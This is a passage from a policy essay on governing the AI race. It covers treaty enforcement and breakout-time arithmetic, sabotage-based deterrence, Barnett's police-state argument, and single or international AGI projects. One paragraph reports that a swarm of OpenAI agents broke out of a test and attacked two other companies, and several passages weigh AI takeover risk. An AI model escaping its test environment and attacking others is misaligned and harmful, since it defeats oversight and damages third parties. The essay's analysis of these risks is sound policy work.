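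The threshold depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 30 rather than 12, the chance of detection would have to reach 74 per cent, and if it were worth 100, 93 per cent. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance is therefore very hard to deter. One that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would value successful cheating at less than 10, and would comply even without inspectors.

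False alarms also raise the threshold. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest state and setting off a race, honesty would be worth only 9.3, and the chance of detection would have to reach 30 per cent.

All of these figures assume that the other side finds out in time. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to build what it forbids. If the breakout time is short, a cheat may finish before anyone notices, or before anyone who has noticed can do anything about it. Suppose inspectors have the same chance of discovering a secret project every month. To reach 2/9 before it is too late, that monthly chance would have to be:

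| Breakout time | If the other side can respond at once | If responding takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 12 months | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| 3 months | 8.0% | 22% |
| 2 months | 12% | No chance is high enough |

The argument that an agreement could not be enforced is strongest if building the forbidden AI would take only a few months. Even perfect inspectors could be useless if this breakout time is two months, while fairly poor inspectors are good enough if it is a year or more.

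The coalition could make breakout much slower by destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, since a cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring instead. They would still let the council limit how many new chips the world makes each year.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models what may happen without such a limit. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, but one that began two years later would need less than six. As this time shortens, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit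 of the agreement.

In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. Gan assumes the payoffs and sets the other numbers to illustrate a scenario, so 19 months is not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement that freezes AI while data centres keep growing will become harder to enforce every month.

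Gan also finds that agreements are harder to police when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower whose compute matched the leader's would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A large American lead would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, but would give China less reason to sign.

### A treaty that does not ban anything in advance

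A milder treaty would give governments less reason to cheat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they accepted close supervision. The lowest thresholds in those proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold.

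These institutes would test each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors would examine the company's security and how it manages risk. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to pause development. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. To check compliance, states would use customs and financial records, remote monitoring and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues list these methods from most to least feasible, and rank all of them as more feasible than devices built into chips.

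In the detection calculation, a state that could keep building AI might value the treaty at 11 rather than 10, and a detection chance of 11 per cent would then be enough. But breakout would be very fast under the conditional treaty, because every leading developer would keep its staff, data centres and unfinished models, and could leave the treaty by ignoring an order to pause. A cheat under the MIRI draft would have to assemble a secret project.

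Inspectors would also have to decide whether a model poses an "unacceptable" risk, which is much vaguer than whether a training run went above 10^24 FLOP. They could calculate the compute from how many chips a developer used and for how long, but risk is a matter of judgement, and the British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Each institute might get full access only to models built in its own country, so the United States would have to rely on a Chinese body's assurance that a Chinese model was safe. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five organisations there did similar work between them.

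The conditional treaty would still be useful, because its reporting rules and audits could begin now and would produce the records that a stricter agreement needs. MIRI's plan also comes in stages, starting with joint declarations on banned uses of AI and secure channels between officials. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 look rather like these first steps.

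### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Rivals could also deter each other without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States might begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supplies and finally its data centres.

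Sabotaging another state's AI programme is attractive because it does not require trust or a negotiated text, and states have done something similar before. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a cyberweapon with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later the two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so the sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it. Sabotage would probably only delay an AI programme too, because the researchers, the algorithms and any copies of the model would survive the destruction of a data centre.

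The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that wanted to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to attack first. It would have to judge how close the rival was without inspectors or an agreed threshold. If AI research became fully automated, the state might have only weeks to act after noticing the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry about a missile fired on a mistaken suspicion is most serious in such a case.

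Sabotage also gives states a reason to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to check. An agreement that includes inspections gives them some reason to do the opposite.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of these problems. They suggest that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspections. These are good ideas, but rivals would have to negotiate which actions would provoke an attack and who may carry out inspections, which is most of what makes a treaty difficult.

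## The argument that stopping AI would require authoritarian control

Inspections that miss most violations may still deter a government for a few years. A halt lasting decades is harder to maintain, because chips and algorithms keep improving and make the forbidden AI easier to build. For this reason, Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, argued that maintaining such a halt would probably require a global police state. He made the argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay for an online debate in September 2023.

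### Barnett's premises

By an indefinite halt, Barnett means legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Advanced AI here means AI that can cheaply do nearly all intellectual work. He put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent. In steps, his argument is:

1. An indefinite halt has to hold against every country, company and person who could gain by breaking it.
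2. Training gets cheaper every year, so more and more of them could break it.
3. Enforcers would therefore have to control ever smaller actors, as well as the ordinary research that makes training cheaper.
4. Only something like a global police state could do this for more than a few decades.
5. So an indefinite halt will either fail or bring a global police state.

Tax havens are his evidence for the first premise. Governments have a strong interest in keeping taxes on capital high everywhere, but any one country can attract money by setting lower rates, and repeated attempts to stop this have failed. The reward for breaking an AI halt could be far larger, because AI that replaces human workers might make one country richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. A coalition that wanted to enforce the halt in every country would probably have to become a world government, and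 it might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

For the second premise, Barnett starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 in 30 years, and Barnett thinks developers will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about that much compute. That much compute cost roughly $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on chip technology made hardware eleven times as expensive, cancelling the increase would take about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years at that pace. Algorithms improve even faster. In computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every nine months.

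The third premise depends on where better algorithms come from. Barnett thinks they come mostly from small-scale experiments and ideas that researchers share online. To stop them, a police force would have to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.

He admits that the last step is uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. But he worries that the damage would outlast the halt. Decades after reunification, people in the former East Germany still vote for socialist politicians much more often than people in western Germany, and a totalitarian culture might persist in a similar way.

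### Bostrom and Belrose

Barnett's conclusion resembles the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019. It holds that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. One of Bostrom's main worries is a weapon so cheap and simple that almost anyone could make it, because among billions of people somebody would want to use it.

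To show what strict enough policing might look like, Bostrom imagined a world in which everyone must always wear a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Barnett quotes this passage as an example of the methods a world government might use.

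The comparison to neck cameras fits only the later stages of a halt, once people could train dangerous AI at home. Training a capable model today takes a building full of expensive chips, which can be found without such cameras.

The hypothesis also creates a problem for opponents of a halt. If superintelligence will one day be cheap enough to train at home, and a single badly made one could destroy civilisation, the world will face that danger whether or not it halts AI now. Opponents can reply that careful companies would by then have built well-behaved AI that protects everyone else. That is possible, but it assumes that companies can build well-behaved superintelligence on the first attempt, which supporters of a halt doubt.

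Nora Belrose also argued against a pause in the 2023 debate. According to *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, she thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some level of global tyranny. She expected illegal developers to rent chips in countries outside the agreement, and enforcement to become harder as hardware got cheaper and smaller.

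David Manheim, who wanted a regulator like the one that approves medicines, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none has led to global tyranny. He is right about the record, but past treaties dealt with things like warships, missiles and nuclear tests, which no private person could have at home. The record is therefore reassuring while dangerous AI needs a data centre, but less reassuring once it no longer needs one.

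### How soon small actors could train dangerous AI

People on both sides of the debate accept that falling compute requirements are a problem for a halt. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed agreement, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They write that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

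How soon this would happen is easy to calculate. If a capability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then it will take only c operations after t years, where:

t = ln(C/c) / ln(r)

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. If it achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, a cluster of sixteen, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. A very good consumer graphics card would perform about 2 × 10^21 at the same 40 per cent, if it has about a sixth of an H100's speed.

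In about 1.5 years (ln(5)/ln(3)), the 16 chips would therefore need only a year of computing to produce a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today. The single card would reach that point in about 5.7 years (ln(500)/ln(3)). The table shows how these times change with the pace of progress, and adds a capability that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, the size of the illustrative frontier run used earlier.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^24 FLOP: 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP: one card | 3 × 10^26 FLOP: 16 H100s | 3 × 10^26 FLOP: one card |
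|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.2 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years | 6.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 1.5 times | 4 years | 15 years | 18 years | 29 years |
| 1.2 times | 9 years | 34 years | 40 years | 65 years |

The assumptions about the chips matter less than the pace of progress. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit format and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 16 H100s about 5 × 10^23 operations a year and shortens the first wait from 18 months to 8. Cheaper hardware matters somewhat more over time. If prices halve every two and a half years, the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so a threefold yearly improvement becomes roughly fourfold. Another invention as important as the transformer would cut almost two years from every figure in the threefold row.

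These dates mark when small actors could match a given training run, not when they could build something dangerous. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none of them is a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Barnett's estimate for human-level AI happens to equal the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If he is right, a training run the agreement permits would eventually be enough to produce human-level AI, and the coalition would have to keep lowering its limit.

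The single card is also less useful than the arithmetic suggests, because it has too little memory to train a large model by itself. Its owner would have to connect several cards or find a method that needs less memory. However, a determined person could let the training run for more than a year.

The largest uncertainty is whether costs would keep falling during a halt. The threefold trend comes from years when companies spent more and more on AI research and tested their ideas on ever larger clusters. Without that money and those clusters, progress would presumably slow a lot, even if nobody banned research. Hardware progress is even easier to slow, because advanced chips come from a few enormous factories that inspectors can easily find. Barnett's calculation nevertheless assumes that chips would keep getting cheaper during a worldwide ban on chip technology.

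Still, progress would continue, only more slowly. Alexander sees three choices for governments once people can train AI on ordinary machines: ban computers altogether, allow only older and older ones, or accept that somebody will build the AI.

### Short halts and imperfect halts

Barnett's argument is about halts lasting decades, and he says he is quite uncertain about brief ones. A pause of a year or two would end before training costs fell far enough to matter, and pacing would keep the frontier moving ahead of small developers.

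A five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, is harder to classify. At the threefold pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then take about two years on a single card. One that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still take more than six years on 16 H100s. So governments could probably enforce a five-year pause by monitoring data centres if the dangerous capability is well beyond today's frontier, but not if a clever developer could reach it with 10^24 FLOP.

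Barnett argues against even a short pause on the grounds that short pauses tend to become long ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all the country's reactors. American regulators never banned nuclear power, but they tightened the rules until capacity stopped growing around 1990. Barnett expects the same with AI, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. Governments might also be afraid to lift a pause, since developers could then use all the computing power that had accumulated, and capabilities could jump almost overnight.

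These examples support his claim that governments extend temporary bans. But they count against his claim about police states, because Germany and the United States stopped building reactors without becoming police states. Many countries have also banned human cloning for decades with ordinary laws. Alexander makes a similar point about California, which in his view has almost banned building houses. He thinks people a century ago would have said that this required an extremely competent police state.

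*Pause For Thought* includes Barnett's emailed reply to him. He writes that people a century ago would more likely have called zoning an intrusive expansion of government power, and that they would have been right. More importantly, he argues, California's rules work even if Nevada builds freely, while an American ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same model in Switzerland.

This difference is real, but its importance depends on how much harm a single violation would do. If one unauthorised superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI fears, a halt that some developers evade is not much use in the long run. If the danger is more gradual, or if the purpose is to gain time for safety research, a halt that delays most developers by 15 years is valuable even though some will eventually evade it. Barnett's argument therefore applies most strongly to the people who most want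 a halt, because they need the strictest enforcement.

Alexander expects any halt to be temporary. He tried an online tool that in 2023 predicted runaway AI progress by 2040. Even with drastic limits on everyone's computing power, he could not push the date beyond 2070. A thirty-year delay would still give safety researchers a long time to work.

### Watching data centres and watching researchers

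Governments can control a data centre without intruding on anyone's private life. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. Under the MIRI draft, companies would still own their data centres, and someone with a gaming computer would notice no difference.

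However, data centres hold private information, such as people's messages and companies' records, and inspectors who must know what every chip is doing could learn a lot about both. The MIRI draft would log inspectors' access to training data and forbid them to remove storage devices. But it would also require the coalition's technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This helps the two governments check on each other, but offers little protection to people who want to keep information from both.

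Barnett's worry is most serious for research. Under the MIRI draft, governments could not let anyone fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research. Officials would decide what is banned and could change the list as the science changed. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

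The number of people affected depends on whom officials choose to regulate. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, about a million work for the most important hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. A rule for the AI companies' technical staff would resemble the secrecy rules for weapons scientists, but one for everyone who knows the basics would cover a good part of the world's programmers.

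The United States has restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. Until 1996, the government classed cryptography as a munition and used export rules to limit its spread.

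The United States limited research in nuclear physics and cryptography and remained a democracy, so such limits do not inevitably lead to a police state. But these precedents are less encouraging about whether limits would work in a field like AI. Nuclear physicists need rare materials to test an idea, whereas a programmer can test one on a rented computer. Cryptography is the closest comparison, and it spread around the world despite the limits.

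Research limits might not have to work perfectly, though. In the table above, if progress slows from a threefold improvement each year to 1.2 times, one card becomes enough after 34 years instead of 5.7. Officials could achieve much of that slowdown by stopping the large, well-funded projects, even if a few people continued in secret. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and to want a respectable job, so ending funding and publication would achieve much of the slowdown. Scientists may even agree to limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists adopted guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

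A long halt therefore involves a choice between restricting some research from the start and monitoring home computers later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

### If governments would refuse

Even if a long halt would require a police state, calling for a halt may not make a police state much more likely. A reader named Zach made this objection in the comments on Barnett's essay, arguing that people and governments would almost certainly prefer giving up the halt to living under totalitarian control. Alexander agrees, and calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". Treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or the treaties do not work. He expects the public to stop supporting a ban as soon as it interferes with their laptops.

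If this is right, Barnett's argument shows that a long halt would fail, but not that it would bring tyranny. Barnett partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that his argument could be seen as being about feasibility or about bad consequences, and that either way it is a reason not to push for an indefinite pause.

Some critics say both that a long halt to AI is impossible, because governments would refuse the control it needs, and that it would very probably lead to global tyranny. This counts the same probability twice. Suppose tyranny could come about only through that control, and let a be the chance that governments would accept it. The probability of tyranny is then at most a, and the probability that the halt fails is at least 1 − a. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that governments would refuse can therefore put the risk of tyranny at no more than 2 per cent. That might still be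 too much, given how bad a permanent global tyranny would be.

A halt that collapsed after eight years would still have given safety researchers eight more years, though it might also end in a rush to use the accumulated hardware. So the infeasibility of a permanent halt is a reason not to promise one, but it does not settle whether a temporary halt would be worthwhile.

Governments might also build much of the surveillance, fail to stop AI and keep the surveillance anyway. Drug prohibition has similarly led to intrusive policing in many countries without ending the drug trade. In his email to Alexander, Barnett says that governments might try to ban AI worldwide "sloppily, and with severe negative consequences". A failed ban of this kind seems a more realistic danger than a world government, because it does not require governments to agree on anything or to be good at enforcement.

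Barnett also disputes that totalitarianism is unlikely. He told Zach that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments ruled some of the most powerful countries of the last century. These are good reasons to take national tyranny seriously, but they are weaker evidence that a world government is likely, because that would require the great powers to give up their independence. An AI halt would also change little for people whose government already watches them closely, so most of the additional risk would fall on people in democracies.

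Alexander thinks a global police state is more likely if AI does something like launching nuclear weapons, because every government might then overreact. People who now seem certain to refuse neck cameras might accept them in the month after such an event. That is a reason to decide on the limits of enforcement while people are still calm.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but they think the present path is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. A private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps together with government agencies and with very little public oversight. If the company could control the superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold power over the world's most important technology. A halt would give everyone else time to create better institutions.

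This is a good answer to anyone who compares a halt with an imaginary future in which power stays widely spread. AI could also let rulers do without other people's cooperation, whereas a government that enforced a halt would still depend on human soldiers, police and inspectors, who could refuse its orders. Even so, the MIRI draft would leave today's models running, and they can already help a government search recordings and messages on a scale no earlier dictatorship could manage.

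The reply is less convincing from MIRI than it would be from someone more optimistic about safety. One to ten people can rule through a superintelligence only if it does what they want, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to achieve that. They think the most likely result of the present path is that everyone dies. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the first superintelligence obeys its makers, and a 50 per cent chance that they would then seize lasting power. The risk of dictatorship is 5 per cent, and a badly run halt might well carry a higher risk. Someone who instead thinks obedience is 90 per cent likely gets a risk of 45 per cent, but has less reason to want a halt. The main case for MIRI's halt therefore has to be that it prevents extinction.

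MIRI's own earlier assessment was also more cautious. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four possible futures six months before the draft agreement came out. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wants a halt, and not Matthew Barnett.) They rated the risk of a bad lock-in as follows:

| Future | Risk of bad lock-in | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
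| An international halt | Medium | Low |
| Light regulation, much as today | Medium | High |
| An American national project | High | High |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher gave a halt and light regulation the same rating for lock-in. This does not quite contradict the later claim that the present path is far worse, because they expect light regulation to give way to more government involvement as AI becomes strategically important. If that involvement took the form of a national project, the risk of lock-in would be high. But the ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and even they did not consider it safe from lock-in.

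The reply also leaves open what would restrain the enforcers. The American and Chinese vetoes on the agreement's council would protect each government from the other, but not a researcher whom both wanted to silence. If the halt failed after 20 years, the world could have both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

How much intrusion is acceptable depends on how great the danger is. Matthew Barnett says he would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence was too weak. He cites Bertrand Russell, a pacifist who came to believe after 1945 that only a world government could prevent nuclear annihilation, and who wanted to threaten Moscow with nuclear attack to get one. Russell later changed his mind, and the annihilation he feared has not happened.

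Barnett's optimism about AI rested largely on how well GPT-4 behaved. That evidence looks weaker now that a swarm of OpenAI's agents has broken out of a test and attacked two other companies. Supporters of a halt can now cite a real incident as well as abstract arguments. But the incident doesn't come close to proving that superintelligence would kill everyone, and justifying the monitoring of whole populations would require something close to proof.

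### From chip registers to neck cameras

"Stopping AI" could mean anything from a form that chip owners fill in to a camera around every neck. The possible measures, from least to most intrusive, look roughly like this:

| Measure | Who comes under scrutiny | Precedent | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters of chips | Chipmakers, sellers and data centre owners | Inventories of warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | A minimum size that exempts nearly all individuals |
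| Put inspectors in data centres | Data centre operators | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Inspectors may not remove data |
| Check what the chips are doing | Operators and, indirectly, their customers | AI companies' checks for users who try to make biological weapons | Automated checks that disclose only violations |
| Restrict research | Thousands of specialists, or many more if the rules are broad | Secrecy laws for nuclear weapons and inventions | A short public list of banned topics, with review by courts |
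| Track named researchers | The same specialists | The programme that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work | An observer at interviews and a right of appeal |
| Monitor home computers | Billions of people | None on this scale in a democracy | Hard to imagine an adequate one |
| Monitor everyone constantly | Everyone | Police states, with cruder tools | None |

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would only involve checking what chips are doing. MIRI's proposed halt would also restrict research and track researchers. The police state Barnett describes begins with monitoring home computers. Because these measures differ in how intrusive they are, it is a mistake to attack a register of data centres as totalitarian, or to defend tracking scientists by pointing out that nuclear plants have inspectors.

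The severity of a rule matters as well as the number of people under scrutiny. A rule that affects only 5,000 scientists may still be very harsh on them. They might have to give up their careers, explain their work to foreign officials and avoid discussing certain ideas with their students.

The measures are also hard to keep separate over time. If smugglers evade the register, officials will ask for more inspectors, and if algorithms improve, they will ask for limits on research. Scher and colleagues suggest that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could widen the research limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

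A treaty could apply the same principle to the halt as a whole. It could rule out monitoring home computers and provide that the halt ends once enforcing it would require such monitoring. Governments could still break this promise, but they would have to do so openly. The drawback is that anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would know roughly how long they had to wait.

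## Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

Most proposals for managing the AI race lower one risk but raise the other. A treaty that lapses before it has to monitor people's homes gives up some control over AI to limit its enforcers' power. If governments merge the developers, there is less racing, but the merged developer has no competitors. If they spread the technology widely, nobody can monopolise it, but more people have to agree before anyone can slow it down.

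### A single national project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The government might not have to nationalise any company to do this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control who gets scarce supplies and compel companies to accept contracts. If the project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the president could use these powers for such a project without approval from Congress or the courts.

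Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of replacing several projects with one. American companies would no longer race each other, but this gain is smaller than it looks because teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have reduced the racing anyway. Competition also has some benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

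Pooling American compute would have an uncertain effect on the race with China. It might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own compute, try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan. The pooled project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push to win the race could provoke China into joining it.

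A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks the project's models would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and it does not know which effect would be larger.

The effect on power is much clearer. No rival would have the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, such as a secret loyalty in the project's models. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five.

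Forethought calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but its best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Good rules could reduce this danger, but a monopoly would sell its models only because a rule required it to, and governments can change rules. A company with competitors has to sell its models to stay in business.

Someone could accept all of this about power and still want a single project. In reaching its verdict, Forethought assumes that China would speed up enough to cancel the gains, that regulators could ease a race among several companies, and that the government could protect several companies as well as it could protect one. It admits that it could be wrong about each assumption. If the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, as IFP estimates, China may be unable to respond. OpenAI's rule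 that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor does so also suggests that nobody has eased the American race yet.

Whether a single project is a good idea also depends on how dangerous AI is. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter and add 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk is estimated at 8 per cent, the project removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it is a bad idea. If the estimate is 40 per cent, it removes 10 points and adds 3. A high takeover risk is the strongest case for centralising, although someone so worried about takeover might well prefer a halt.

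Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but suggests how to make a centralised project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models. Staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them. It would also plan how to respond if insiders tried to seize power.

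Urgent warnings would go to the top of government through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would help in an emergency but would also tie the project more closely to the president. These features would all restrain careless leaders better than ruthless ones, who could ignore the board once they no longer needed Congress's money or their employees' work.

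### A joint international project

A single president would find it harder to control an AGI project owned by several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors such a project over a purely American one, regulated private companies, or one run by the United Nations. It still lists concentration of power among its main reservations about the idea.

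The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would get shares in the project, cheap but restricted access to its models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued training would lose access to AI-related trade.

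The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. It would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. This would protect them against a reckless American decision, but because they could never outvote the United States, they would have no protection if it refused to act.

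The project would reduce the number of serious rivals, but it would also speed up AI at first. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down later. China would be encouraged to join but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. China might reasonably see an American-controlled monopoly on AGI as an attempt to win the race.

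Members would control the project through money, staff, chips and, as a last resort, force. AGI could earn its own money, do its own research and help defend its own data centres. The project would then need its members less, much as a ruler with AI soldiers would need citizens less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It therefore recommends making the governing arrangements explicitly temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

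Intelsat also began with interim terms. The United States held a majority of the votes in 1964 and gave it up under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats the organisation as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. That is fair, but a satellite network could not help its largest owner ignore the others, whereas AGI might allow the American government to ignore its partners five years after it is developed.

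### Why the terms for ending an agreement matter

An agreement to limit AI also needs a way to end, unless it is meant to be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties states what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their exit terms mostly cover members who want to leave early.

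Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments could raise in steps, and grades seven possible conditions for raising it. One of his criteria is accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough. The last column below is partly inference.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | Any state whose consent is needed |
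| A fixed date | Low | Developers best prepared to sprint when the cap expires |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | States with large stocks of chips |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Anyone willing to stage an incident and keep the cap in place |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | The project, and any state that must belong to it |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | The experts who judge the progress |
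| Conditions written later | Not graded | Whoever writes them |

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing AI development safely. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a government could withdraw at four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is roughly four months, so members would have some time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

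The rule for what happens when governments disagree is as important as the cap's conditions. If the cap lapses after five years unless everyone renews it, a government that wants to race can end it by rejecting every proposal. The country with the most chips and the best unfinished model would then start with an advantage. If the cap stays until everyone agrees to lift it, a government that is behind can keep its rivals from advancing for as long as it likes.

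The MIRI draft takes the second approach. Its limits have no end date, the United States and China must both agree to relax them, and a country that leaves has to disable its AI chips first. This makes a sprint at the end much less likely, but it gives each of the two governments a permanent veto over everyone's AI development.

Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might lift the halt once a cautious, globally monitored project is in place. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would still be under the old limits. If so, the halt would end in a monopoly, and whoever controlled the project would have more power than anyone had during the agreement.

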